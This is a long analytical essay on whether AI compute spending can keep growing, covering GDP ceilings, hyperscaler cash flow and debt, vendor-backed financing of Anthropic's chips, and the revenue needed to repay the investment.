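Epoch AI gives two reasons to expect better algorithms to increase spending on AI compute. The first, which it calls the performance effect, is that the same compute yields a better model, so a large training run becomes more valuable. Epoch AI expected DeepSeek's main innovations to have this effect because they should still work at much larger scale. The second, the substitution effect, is that cheaper AI can replace other inputs, above all human labour. Epoch AI also notes that compute spending rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms improved rapidly.

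That record shows that spending rose despite efficiency gains, but not that the gains caused the rise. Investors were becoming more optimistic over the same years and might have spent as much without them. According to Epoch AI, US spending on computers rose from a negligible share of the economy in 1959 to about 1% in 2000, then fell after the dot-com crash, even though computing kept getting cheaper. One explanation is saturation, since a second phone adds little. Martens cites work by the economist William Nordhaus on phones, computers and telecommunications services, which found no conclusive evidence that rapid price declines raised or lowered these sectors' shares of the economy.

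Epoch AI accepts that AI spending could level off in the same way if AI stayed at about the level of chatbots. Its forecast depends on AI learning to do a wide range of human work. So the same fall in costs gives investors a reason to spend more if they expect AI to learn that work, and to spend less if they don't.

### What a smooth record can tell a forecaster

In the ordering example, the developer's new orders grow from $30 billion to $90 billion, exactly on trend, in the years before they stop. A trend fitted to those years would fit the data perfectly because everyone's expectations stayed the same throughout. The statistical intervals around real AI trends have a similar weakness, since resampling past data can't capture a future change in expectations.

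The length of the record gives a rough idea of how much a run of good years should count. By Laplace's rule of succession, if something has happened *n* years running and one knows nothing else about it, the chance that it will happen in each of the next *k* years is

(n + 1) ÷ (n + k + 1)

By Laplace's rule of succession, six years of rapid growth in AI spending imply a 64% chance of four more. Sixty years of falling computing costs, a period that included several slumps in demand, imply a 94% chance of four more. The rule assumes that a trend's yearly risk of ending stays constant. In Soros's account, that risk grows during a boom as companies borrow more and investors' expectations move further from what the companies can earn, so even 64% may be too high.

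Forecasts of AI spending can change how much is spent. A published projection may lead investors to fund the growth it predicts, which makes continued growth weaker evidence that the forecaster's method was sound. Warnings can reduce spending instead. If lenders heed the Fed and developers order as cautiously as Amodei recommended in 2025, the boom may slow without a crash, and the warnings will look mistaken. If lenders all withdraw at once, the warnings could help cause a crash.

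## How large can AI spending grow relative to the economy?

Even if investors never lost confidence in AI, the size of the economy would limit spending on it. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year, and people need much of it for food, housing and health care. How long AI spending would take to reach a given share of GDP depends on its share today and on how fast AI spending and GDP grow.

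### The time to a ceiling

If spending multiplies by *g* each year and GDP multiplies by *h*, spending's share of GDP multiplies by *g*/*h*. A share that starts at *s* becomes *s* × (*g*/*h*)^*T* after *T* years. Setting this equal to a ceiling *c* and taking natural logarithms gives

T = ln(c ÷ s) ÷ (ln g − ln h)

Cottier and colleagues expected the most expensive model to cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, put US GDP at about $31.5 trillion in 2026 and assume that it grows 3% a year. A $1 billion run is then about 0.003% of GDP, and a ceiling of 1% is 315 times as high. If training costs keep growing 3.5 times a year, Epoch AI's estimate of the recent rate, the time to the ceiling is

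T = ln 315 ÷ (ln 3.5 − ln 1.03) = 5.75 ÷ 1.22 = 4.7 years

At the slower rate that Cottier and colleagues measured, 2.4 times a year, it is 6.8 years.

Total spending on AI hardware would probably reach a limit before a single training run cost 1% of GDP. Under Cottier and colleagues' depreciation rule, chips lose about 8% of their purchase price over a 90-day run, so a run costing 1% of GDP would need chips worth nearly 13% of GDP. Even a nine-month run at that cost would need chips worth more than 4% of GDP.

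### How much of the economy AI takes now

Estimates of AI's current share of US GDP differ by a factor of three.

| What the estimate counts | Period | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, worldwide | 2025 | 1.2% |
| The same five companies | 2026 (forecast) | 2.4% |
| Capital expenditure of large technology companies, from their filings | First quarter of 2026, at a yearly rate | 2.0% |
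| All computing infrastructure in the United States | First quarter of 2026 | 1.5% |
| The AI-related part of that infrastructure | First quarter of 2026 | 0.8% |

The first two rows come from Wachter and Wachter. The third uses company figures that the Federal Reserve (2026) collected, which total about $156 billion for the quarter. The last two come from Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), which puts computing infrastructure at an average of about 0.7% of GDP from 2015 to 2022.

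The company figures are higher partly because they include spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and because they cover data centres worldwide but are divided by US GDP. Epoch AI counts only investment in the United States, adding up data-centre construction, networking equipment and the amount by which computer purchases exceed their 2015–2022 trend.

Two rough adjustments remove most of the gap. The first is to subtract the $155 billion the five companies spent in 2022, before the AI boom, from the 2026 yearly rate of $624 billion. That leaves $469 billion, or 1.5% of GDP. The second is to count only investment in the United States, which Epoch AI assumes is about 70% of the largest cloud companies' total. That leaves about 1% of GDP, close to Epoch AI's own estimate of 0.8%.

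Company accounts can also miss AI spending. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) warn in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve research note, that large technology companies increasingly lease data centres, so their capital expenditure may understate the build-out. The five-company total also excludes other owners of AI data centres. Wachter and Wachter estimate that xAI and four smaller cloud providers spent another $38 billion in 2025, which would add 10% to it.

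National accounts don't report AI spending separately, so Epoch AI has to estimate how much companies would have spent on computers without AI. This method would undercount AI spending if companies paid for AI servers by delaying purchases of office computers, and overcount it if they would have spent more on ordinary computers anyway. Soto and colleagues expect such estimates to become less reliable as more time passes since the boom began.

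AI spending as a share of GDP differs from AI's contribution to GDP growth, because GDP excludes imports and most AI chips come from Asia. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), economists at the Bank of Italy, find that investment in computing and software boosted US demand exceptionally in 2025, but that its effect on GDP was much smaller after subtracting imported hardware. Imports shouldn't be subtracted when estimating a ceiling on spending, because American companies have to pay for chips wherever they are made.

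The ratio also depends on which economy spending is compared with. Because the companies borrow and sell worldwide, one could instead use Epoch AI's global figure, almost 1% of world output.

### How little a higher ceiling buys

In 2025 the five companies' capital expenditure rose 69%. If total AI capital expenditure is 2% of US GDP and grows 70% a year, the time it takes to reach 6% is

T = ln(6 ÷ 2) ÷ (ln 1.7 − ln 1.03) = 1.10 ÷ 0.50 = 2.2 years

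At 6% of GDP, AI spending would make up about a third of all US private fixed investment, which covers homes, factories, equipment and software. If the ceiling were higher, spending would reach it not much later.

| Ceiling, as a share of US GDP | $1 billion training run growing 3.5-fold a year | Total spending growing 70% a year from 2% | Total spending growing 30% a year from 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
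| 3% | 5.6 years | 0.8 years | 1.7 years |
| 6% | 6.2 years | 2.2 years | 4.7 years |
| 12% | 6.7 years | 3.6 years | 7.7 years |
| 24% | 7.3 years | 5.0 years | 10.7 years |

At 70% annual growth, AI spending takes about 17 months longer to reach a ceiling twice as high, such as 12% of GDP instead of 6%. For the training run, doubling the ceiling adds seven months. Slowing growth from 70% to 30% more than doubles the time to reach any of these ceilings.

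How long AI spending can keep growing depends about as much on its present share of GDP as on the ceiling. If that share is 0.8%, as Epoch AI has it, instead of 2%, spending would take four years to reach 6%. Faster GDP growth makes little difference at normal rates, since 5% a year instead of 3% would add only about a month.

Solving the same equation for *g* gives the fastest growth that a ceiling allows over a chosen period:

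g = h × (c ÷ s)^(1/T)

If AI spending takes ten years to rise from 2% to 6% of GDP, it will grow only about 15% a year. Even if it rose to equal all of US GDP by the end of the decade, it would grow at most 52% a year on average. Spending growth would probably slow well before spending reached a ceiling, so *T* is best read as the longest the current growth rate could last.

### Ceilings that earlier forecasters proposed

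In 2018 OpenAI researchers reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. Ryan Carey, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, responded that companies were achieving this growth mainly by spending more. *On AI and Compute*, a forum post from March 2019, summarises his argument that compute per dollar was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly than the compute used in these runs, so even companies the size of Google and Amazon could keep up the pace for only about two and a half more years. The post called this a likely upper limit, because companies would be reluctant to take money from other research.

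Carey was right that budgets drove the trend and that it could not last, but it ended much sooner than the limit he gave. He projected that if the trend continued, a training run in late 2019 would cost about $700 million. GPT-3, released half a year later, cost about $2 million.

The post also expected a training run of roughly 10²⁵ FLOP within five years, even if growth slowed. GPT-4 passed that level in March 2023, four years later. The figure was a rough estimate of the computation a human brain performs in 18 years, which is much less certain than GPT-4's training compute.

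*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, extrapolates the growth in training compute and prices it at Google's cloud rates, about $450 per petaFLOPS-day. A petaFLOPS-day is the work of a machine that performs a thousand trillion operations a second for a day. At the end of 2021, a training run on the trendline would have used just over a million petaFLOPS-days and cost more than $450 million. At constant prices, a run on the trendline would cost more than the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023 and more than US GDP by June 2026.

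The formula gives the same date. With GDP at about $23 trillion at the end of 2021,

T = ln(23,000 ÷ 0.45) ÷ (ln 11.5 − ln 1.03) = 10.8 ÷ 2.41 = 4.5 years

Cheaper computing would have made little difference to when the trendline crossed GDP. It would cross in November 2026 if compute per dollar doubled every four years, and in May 2027 if it doubled every two years. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years and might already have done so. GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute that the trendline predicted.

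Growth in compute did fall below the old trend, which by July 2025 would have required a training run about a thousand times as large as Grok 4's, the largest known. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that the compute used by notable models has grown four to fivefold a year on average since 2010.

Lohn and Musser were less accurate about what would replace the trend. They expected compute to keep growing, but progress to depend more on better algorithms and less on scaling up. Developers also kept scaling up, and Grok 4's final training run cost about 250 times as much as GPT-3's had five years earlier.

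Capital expenditure at five of the largest technology companies was $155 billion in 2022 and $150 billion in 2023, so a forecaster in early 2024 would have seen no growth. The companies' combined forecast for 2026 is $755 billion, about five times the 2023 total. A ceiling on spending can rule out 11.5-fold growth, but it doesn't show whether spending will next grow fivefold, twofold or not at all.

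Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of when transformative AI might arrive capped the cost of the largest training run at 1% of GDP, so the cap rises as the economy grows. No run has come close to it. Grok 4's cost an estimated $500 million, or about 0.0016% of US GDP, which is roughly 600 times below the cap. The 1% figure is a judgement about how much a developer would be willing to pay, and there is no direct evidence for it. But if spending grows 3.5-fold a year, a cap three times higher or lower would change the date when spending reaches it by only about 11 months. The hardware needed for such a run is a more serious difficulty, because its total cost would be a much larger share of GDP than the cost of the run itself.

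### A $200 billion supercomputer in 2030

Pilz and colleagues extended the trend in the largest AI supercomputers, the chip clusters that developers use for training. They collected data on about 500 systems built since 2019 and fitted trends to the 57 that were among the world's ten fastest when they began operating. The hardware cost of these systems grew by a factor of 1.9 a year (90% interval 1.8 to 2.1). The leading system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, cost an estimated $7 billion.

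| Date | Hardware cost of the leading system (2025 dollars) | AI chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 (actual) | $7 billion | 200,000 | 300 MW |
| June 2026 | $14 billion | 300,000 | 600 MW |
| June 2028 | $50 billion | 800,000 | 2 GW |
| June 2030 | $200 billion | 2 million | 9 GW |

A $200 billion system would cost about 0.6% of US GDP in 2030. Pilz and colleagues estimated that the buildings would cost about another $90 billion, bringing the total to nearly 0.9%. They thought companies could probably find the money and the chips, but that electricity would be harder to secure. By early 2025 Microsoft had announced plans to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year, and OpenAI had announced up to $500 billion over four years for its Stargate project.

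Across the 90% interval for the growth rate, the projected cost of the 2030 system ranges from about $150 billion to $340 billion. The cost of the leading system has also grown very unevenly. It rose from $200 million in June 2019 to $900 million in June 2024, about 35% a year, and then almost eightfold in the next nine months. Pilz and colleagues' data also cover only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and their estimate for an individual system can be wrong by a factor of three.

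Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, compared with every nine months in the earlier data. If price-performance improves 1.49-fold a year, the cost of the leading system would grow about 2.2-fold a year and exceed $400 billion by mid-2030. This estimate relies on only about two years of records.

The supercomputer projection is also a check on the projected cost of training runs. A 90-day run on a $200 billion system would use up about $16 billion of its value. If a training run costs $1 billion at the start of 2027 and that cost grows 2.4-fold a year, it would reach about $20 billion by June 2030, which is close to the $16 billion figure. At 3.5-fold growth it would exceed $70 billion, too much for a 90-day run on one such system. Developers could spend that much by running for longer or by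 splitting a run across several sites, which Pilz and colleagues expect to become more common as electricity gets harder to obtain. Otherwise, either supercomputers would have to grow faster than projected or training costs would have to grow more slowly.

### If AI makes the economy bigger

All these calculations assume that the economy grows at its usual pace. If AI does a large part of the world's work, output could grow much faster and allow more spending on AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI wrote that continued scaling would eventually require "an economic transformation".

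Faster GDP growth alone wouldn't delay a ceiling on AI spending for long. If GDP grew 20% a year, AI spending growing 70% a year would take 3.2 years to rise from 2% to 6% of GDP, instead of 2.2. But investors who expected such growth might accept a much higher ceiling.

*GATE* (2025) introduces Epoch AI's simulation of this possibility. In it, investment buys chips and pays for research that improves chips and algorithms. Some of the computing power trains models, and larger models can do more kinds of work. The remaining computing power runs "digital workers", which add to output, and part of that output pays for more chips. A hypothetical planner chooses how much to invest each year to make a typical household as well off as possible over its lifetime.

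With its default settings, the simulation immediately puts about 20% of world output into AI, nearly $20 trillion a year. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report a figure of $25 trillion for 2025, which is 24% of world output and about 65 times what the five largest companies spent that year. They explain the figure by how much AI could earn. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI could capture much of that if it could do all their work. Spending $25 trillion could pay for itself if it brought full automation forward by just half a year.

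That argument depends on how likely full automation is and how much of the gain investors keep. Suppose the extra spending has a 10% chance of bringing automation forward by a year, and the companies paying for it keep a tenth of the $50 trillion gain. Their expected return is then $500 billion, close to what companies actually spend. The 10% chance and the one-tenth share are invented, but the example shows that investors can accept the simulation's logic and still invest only a small fraction of $25 trillion.

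Potlogea and Ho tried some of these adjustments. Assuming that developers capture only part of the value of their research barely changed investment in the first year. When they also assumed a 50% chance that AI could never do more than 30% of tasks, investment fell to about 15% of world output, still far above actual investment. They suggest that investors may also fear regulation or taxes, or doubt that AI can do physical work without expensive robots. They could not identify the main cause of the gap. They take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but accept that investors may know something important that the simulation leaves out.

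Another reason for caution is that the model's default settings produce 23% growth in the world economy in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely. Epoch AI advises treating the results as qualitative, not as precise forecasts. Critics disagree about whether the forecasts are too high or too low. Sceptics point out that the model ignores how slowly companies adopt new technology, while some AI researchers think it underestimates how fast AI could improve its own software.

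The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, praised it but raised an objection that affects its investment figure: companies competing for profits invest a different amount from a planner who weighs the whole world's benefits. Companies don't receive all the benefits of their research, which would make them invest too little. But they also don't bear all the risks it creates, and a race for a dominant position could make them invest too much. Golub also questioned the model's assumption that the ease of replacing human workers with AI stays fixed, since it is likely to change as AI improves.

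Wachter and Wachter work in the opposite direction. They start with what companies are spending and ask how productive AI would have to be to justify it. In 2022 the five companies invested $155 billion. If a quarter of their equipment wore out each year and they were only replacing it, they owned about $620 billion of it. In the model, a company whose productivity rises by a factor *m* wants *m* times as much equipment. Buying it, and replacing what wears out over four years, would cost

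620 × (0.25 + *m* − 1 + 3 × 0.25 × *m*) = 620 × (1.75*m* − 0.75) billion dollars

The five companies' investment from 2024 to 2027 totals $2,452 billion, including forecasts and estimates for the last two years. Solving for *m* gives 2.7, so the spending makes sense if AI has made this part of the economy about 2.7 times as productive.

They then assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029 and again in 2030, which gives three scenarios. The last column divides AI investment by the model's own output.

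| Scenario | Chance | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output | Yearly AI investment afterwards | Investment as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further jump | 25% | 5% | 8% | $441 billion | 1.5% |
| One further jump | 50% | 20% | 19% | $1,186 billion | 3.5% |
| Two further jumps | 25% | 58% | 39% | $3,192 billion | 7.2% |

In this model, companies need only about 7% of output to replace worn-out equipment even when AI produces 39% of output, though they would spend more while still expanding. If AI does not make another jump, investment falls to less than half of the $1,090 billion estimated for 2027. Spending in the model therefore stays at its current level only if AI keeps improving dramatically.

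Wachter and Wachter assumed the 50% chances because that value expresses the greatest possible uncertainty. The estimate of 2.7 also relies on company-by-company projections for 2027, since none of the five had published guidance for that year. The companies' spending is worldwide, while most of the model's other figures are for the United States.

The larger problem is that the method takes companies' judgement as given. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that their estimate measures the productivity gain managers believe in, and that managers may be caught up in a bubble. Each company may also be investing as if it will win a market that not all five can win. Wachter and Wachter tested this by treating each company as the only survivor, and the implied gain ranged from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle. Competition alone therefore need not explain the high estimate, but each of the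 five could still be wrong about AI.

By contrast, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024, from the tasks AI can do, that AI would raise economy-wide productivity by only about 0.7% over ten years. If he is right, the spending of 2024 to 2027 is far too high, and the economy will not grow enough to raise the ceiling on AI spending. Wachter and Wachter's model also assumes that investors worldwide will supply as much money as AI companies want at a fixed rate of return.

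## Can company cash flow, debt and AI revenue keep paying for the growth?

Until recently, the largest buyers of AI chips hardly needed outside investors, because their other businesses brought in enough cash. Forecasters call these companies hyperscalers, meaning the biggest cloud and data-centre owners, usually Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Operating cash flow is the cash a company's business generates before any investment, and free cash flow is what remains after subtracting capital expenditure. When free cash flow is negative, the company has to spend its savings, borrow or sell shares to keep investing.

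### When spending overtook cash flow

In June 2026, Epoch AI compared capital expenditure with operating cash flow in the five companies' quarterly filings. It fitted an exponential trend to each, from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Capital expenditure had grown about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%, and the two lines met around the third quarter of 2026. At those rates, a company that spends 70% of its operating cash flow reaches 100% in

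ln(1 ÷ 0.7) ÷ (ln 1.70 − ln 1.23) = 0.357 ÷ 0.324 = 1.1 years

The crossing date ranged from the second to the fourth quarter of 2026 when Epoch AI started the cash-flow trend at earlier dates. Adjusting for seasonality delayed the crossing by about a quarter.

Third-quarter filings show that spending did overtake cash flow. The table gives figures in billions of dollars, compiled by the Chinese brokerage CSC Financial and reported in 中金在线's *中信建投：AI算力投入与商业化形成联动 继续看好网安、国产GPU及SaaS* (2026).

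| Company | Crossing date on Epoch AI's trend | Operating cash flow, Q3 2026 | Capital expenditure, Q3 2026 | Free cash flow, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Mid-2026 | 42.4 | 75.9 | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | Q1 2027 | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 |
| Meta | Q3 2027 | 32.8 | 33.9 | −1.2 |
| Microsoft | Q3 2028 | 58.0 | 39.4 | +18.6 |
| All four | – | 175.5 | 200.5 | −25.0 |

Oracle is missing from these figures, but it had already crossed by June, so including it would probably widen the gap.

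The four companies' combined capital expenditure overtook their operating cash flow when projected, although neither followed its trend that quarter. Capital expenditure was 108% higher than a year earlier, and operating cash flow only 10% higher. Meta's capital expenditure overtook its operating cash flow a year earlier than projected, and Alphabet's did so three quarters early, in the second quarter. Fortune (2026) describes this as the first time in Alphabet's history that more cash left the company than entered it.

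Some of the shortfall was temporary. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European fine during the quarter (IBTimes UK, *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*, 2026) and put another $3.2 billion into inventory, partly to sell its AI chips to other companies. Without these, its free cash flow would have been about −$0.7 billion. Amazon collects much of its cash in the last quarter of the year. Over the twelve months to September, the four companies still had $62 billion of free cash flow, Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX*, but that was 70% less than a year earlier.

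A company can be profitable while its free cash flow is negative. Amazon (2026) reported its highest operating margin ever in the same quarter, because accounts spread the cost of a data centre over the years in which the company uses it. It has also recovered from a cash shortfall before. Its free cash outflow reached $23.5 billion in the year to June 2022, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Just Reported $42B in Negative Free Cash Flow* (2026), and by September 2025 it had an inflow of $14.8 billion. But that recovery began in 2023, when the five companies' combined capital expenditure didn't grow.

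### What companies and analysts expect

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. This includes finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat as purchases. The four companies' forecasts for 2026 total $720–740 billion: about $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Alphabet, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion because suppliers delivered some capacity late.

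The four companies had spent about $515 billion by the end of September, so their forecasts imply spending of $205 billion to $225 billion in the last quarter, roughly the same as in the third. Amazon's forecast of $220 billion for the year looks too low. Subtracting the other three companies' spending from the $515 billion leaves about $179 billion for Amazon, so it would have to halve its quarterly spending to meet its forecast.

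None of the four has given a figure for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four could spend $1 trillion in total. LaC News24 (2026) reports that Bank of America estimates hyperscaler spending of up to $1,163 billion, with a cash shortfall of about $163 billion.

Analysts expect the growth to stop after that. The table compares the consensus forecast from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* with what spending would be if it kept growing 70% a year.

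| Year | Consensus ($ trillion) | 70% a year from 2026 ($ trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2027 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 2028 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 2029 | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| 2030 | 1.2 | 6.5 |

Slok (2026), in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*, puts the plateau at roughly 3% of US GDP in each year from 2027 to 2029, up from 1.4% in 2025. If analysts are right, the computing power that hyperscalers buy each year would grow only as fast as chips improve, about 1.5-fold a year at the recent rate. The computing power bought across the industry tripled in 2025.

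However, analysts have predicted the slowdown too early several times. FactSet (2026) notes that they have repeatedly raised their estimates and moved the expected peak in growth later. The consensus is therefore weak evidence about when growth will slow, though it does show that few analysts expect 70% growth to last.

Oracle has gone further than the analysts and expects its capital expenditure to peak in its fiscal years 2027 and 2028 and fall in fiscal 2029, which begins in June 2028, according to 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026). Oracle says it will fund its growth itself from then on. Of the five companies, it has the least room to borrow. In July the rating agency S&P cut its credit rating to one notch above speculative grade, citing negative free cash flow and dependence on a few customers. Oracle's spending on AI may fall less than its capital expenditure, because it has signed data-centre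 leases of 15 to 19 years that start between fiscal 2027 and 2029. The leases total almost three times its planned capital expenditure for fiscal 2027.

### How far borrowing can stretch the trend

The five companies' new debt rose from 9% of their capital expenditure in fiscal 2024 to 32% in the year to mid-2026. They issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026. Alphabet also began selling shares again, with an $84.75 billion offering in June. In the third quarter, it raised $28.7 billion from bonds and $12.4 billion from shares.

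Four of the five can borrow much more. Each owes no more than about one year's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, and FactSet thinks downgrades are unlikely soon. Still, borrowing can't sustain a 70% trend for long. Suppose capital expenditure and operating cash flow both start at $700 billion a year, close to the four companies' rate in the third quarter, and grow at the rates Epoch AI measured.

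| Year | Capital expenditure ($ billion) | Operating cash flow ($ billion) | Gap ($ billion) | Total gap so far ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,190 | 861 | 329 | 329 |
| 2 | 2,023 | 1,059 | 964 | 1,293 |
| 3 | 3,439 | 1,303 | 2,136 | 3,429 |

The five companies' total debt was about $700 billion in mid-2026. By the end of the second year, they would have to raise almost twice that in new money, and by the end of the third, almost five times that. Bank of America's forecast for 2027 implies a far smaller gap, which looks easy to finance.

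Companies can also avoid borrowing by leasing data centres that other firms build with borrowed money. The five hyperscalers have about $820 billion of lease-related commitments that don't yet appear as debts on their balance sheets, so their reported debt understates what they have promised to pay. These commitments also make spending harder to cut in a downturn.

### How lenders financed Anthropic's chips

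AI developers have far less cash than hyperscalers and no long record of steady profits to show lenders. When Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that investors have since provided for the project.

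The largest part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led the lending, and Blackstone and several banks took part. The borrower is a company created only for this deal, which buys the chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years, and repays the lenders from Anthropic's payments. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the chips arrive, so the debt grows roughly in step with the equipment that secures it.

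Broadcom, which profits when Google deploys more TPUs, has agreed to cover part of the losses if Anthropic stops paying. This is vendor-supported financing, in which a supplier backs a loan to its own customer, as Nvidia has done for an OpenAI affiliate. The lenders fall into three groups, called tranches.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support | Order of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
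| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Yes | Before B |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | Last |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips. The sale proceeds go to the A1 and A2 lenders first, and Broadcom pays them whatever they are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. Suppose Anthropic stopped paying just after the lenders had released all the money, before it had repaid anything.

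| The chips sell for | A1 and A2 lenders lose | Broadcom pays | B lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32 billion | nothing | nothing | $2.5 billion |
| $10 billion | nothing | $20 billion | $4.5 billion |
| nothing | $1 billion | $29 billion | $4.5 billion |

Broadcom would therefore bear most of a large loss, probably at a bad time. Anthropic is most likely to default when demand for AI is weak, which is also when used chips would sell for little and Broadcom's own orders would be falling.

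The B lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders. Epoch AI treats this as the most that Broadcom's promise could be worth to an investor, because A2 lenders also get their money back first. The gap also gives a rough idea of the risk. An 8.5% loan earns the same on average as a safe 5.75% loan if it loses about 2.5% of its value a year:

1 − 1.0575 ÷ 1.085 = 0.025

If a default wiped out the B lenders completely, the implied chance of default would be 2.5% a year, or about 12% over five years. If they recovered half their money, the five-year chance would be about 23%. Lenders also charge extra for taking risks, so they probably had a lower chance in mind.

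The other roughly $15.2 billion pays for data centres at five sites with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. A different developer or joint venture builds each one with borrowed money and leases it to the cloud company Fluidstack, which supplies Anthropic. Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. At the developer TeraWulf's Lake Mariner site, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease or pay a lump sum towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares. The Lake Mariner debt still has an interest rate of 7.75%, higher than that of the A2 loans. Epoch AI thinks the higher rate may reflect possible construction delays and the limits on Google's support.

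Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of computing power. Investors arranged much of the debt for Anthropic's computing power before its revenue jumped to more than $47 billion a year by May 2026, so they were willing to lend against expected growth. But Broadcom supported 87% of the money for the chips, and this is only one borrower, whose revenue then grew about fivefold in five months.

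The arrangement also relies on suppliers that can afford to make such promises. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to extend it to more than 20 gigawatts for several developers by 2028. If Broadcom gave the same support per gigawatt, its exposure would approach $580 billion. Broadcom would need partners, or lenders would have to accept more of the risk and charge more for it.

### What revenue would justify the spending

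The money to repay lenders and shareholders eventually has to come from customers. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion to more than $47 billion in the first five months of 2026, and OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February. The cloud infrastructure market grew 55% from a year earlier to $167.7 billion in the third quarter, according to Synergy Research figures in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Its growth has sped up for twelve quarters in a row, and AI services make up about a third of the market, or roughly $220 billion a year. Much of the AI developers' revenue goes to cloud companies, so adding the two together would count some of the money twice.

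How much revenue the spending needs depends on how long the chips last. FactSet estimates that computing equipment makes up about 60% of data-centre spending in 2026. Suppose that a company invests $100 billion, of which $60 billion goes on chips and servers that last six years and $40 billion on buildings and power equipment that last 20. Its investors want a 10% return. The yearly payment that repays an investment with interest is

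investment × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

where *r* is the return and *n* the number of years. That gives $13.8 billion a year for the chips and $4.7 billion for the rest, or $18.5 billion in total. If electricity, staff and other running costs take 40% of revenue, the company needs 18.5 ÷ 0.6 = $31 billion of revenue a year. The last column applies the same sum to the $777 billion that hyperscalers are expected to spend in 2026.

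| Life of the chips | Yearly revenue needed per $100 billion | Yearly revenue needed for 2026 spending |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $31 billion | $240 billion |
| 4 years | $39 billion | $310 billion |
| 3 years | $48 billion | $370 billion |

Cloud revenue in the third quarter was about $60 billion higher than a year earlier, which is also about $240 billion a year. So if chips last six years, cloud revenue is growing about fast enough to pay for 2026's investment. The match is rough because Meta uses its data centres mainly for its own products, Amazon's spending includes warehouses, and some of the cloud companies' best customers are AI developers spending investors' money. Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon report contracts for about $1.8 trillion of future sales, but FactSet warns that cloud companies depend heavily on OpenAI and Anthropic.

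On the consensus forecast, hyperscalers will spend about $5.8 trillion from 2025 to 2030. Assuming chips last six years, that investment needs about $1.8 trillion a year in extra revenue by the early 2030s, more than two and a half times the current size of the cloud market. That revenue would be under 4% of the roughly $50 trillion that workers worldwide earn each year, so the target is plausible if AI takes over a modest part of their work, but very hard to reach otherwise.

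Reported profits are a poor guide to whether the investment is paying off, because depreciation lags behind spending. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter but charged only $8.4 billion of depreciation against its profit (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Alphabet says its servers generally last six years and its data centres between seven and 40. Assuming six years for servers and 20 for data centres, each quarter of spending at that level adds about $1.6 billion to quarterly depreciation, so the charge would keep rising for years even if spending stopped growing.

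Investors such as Michael Burry argue that the chips will be useful for only three or four years. FactSet finds that rental and resale prices for chips launched three to six years ago support longer estimates for now, partly because computing power is scarce. If the scarcity ended, revenue per chip would fall and companies would retire old chips sooner, so they would need more revenue to cover their spending just as revenue became harder to earn.

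### Training budgets that maximise profit

Developers could also spend too much on training even while customers pay well for AI. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, model a developer that chooses the size of its model, the amount of training data and the number of tokens (pieces of text) it sells, so as to maximise

profit = tokens sold × price per token − training cost − cost of running the model

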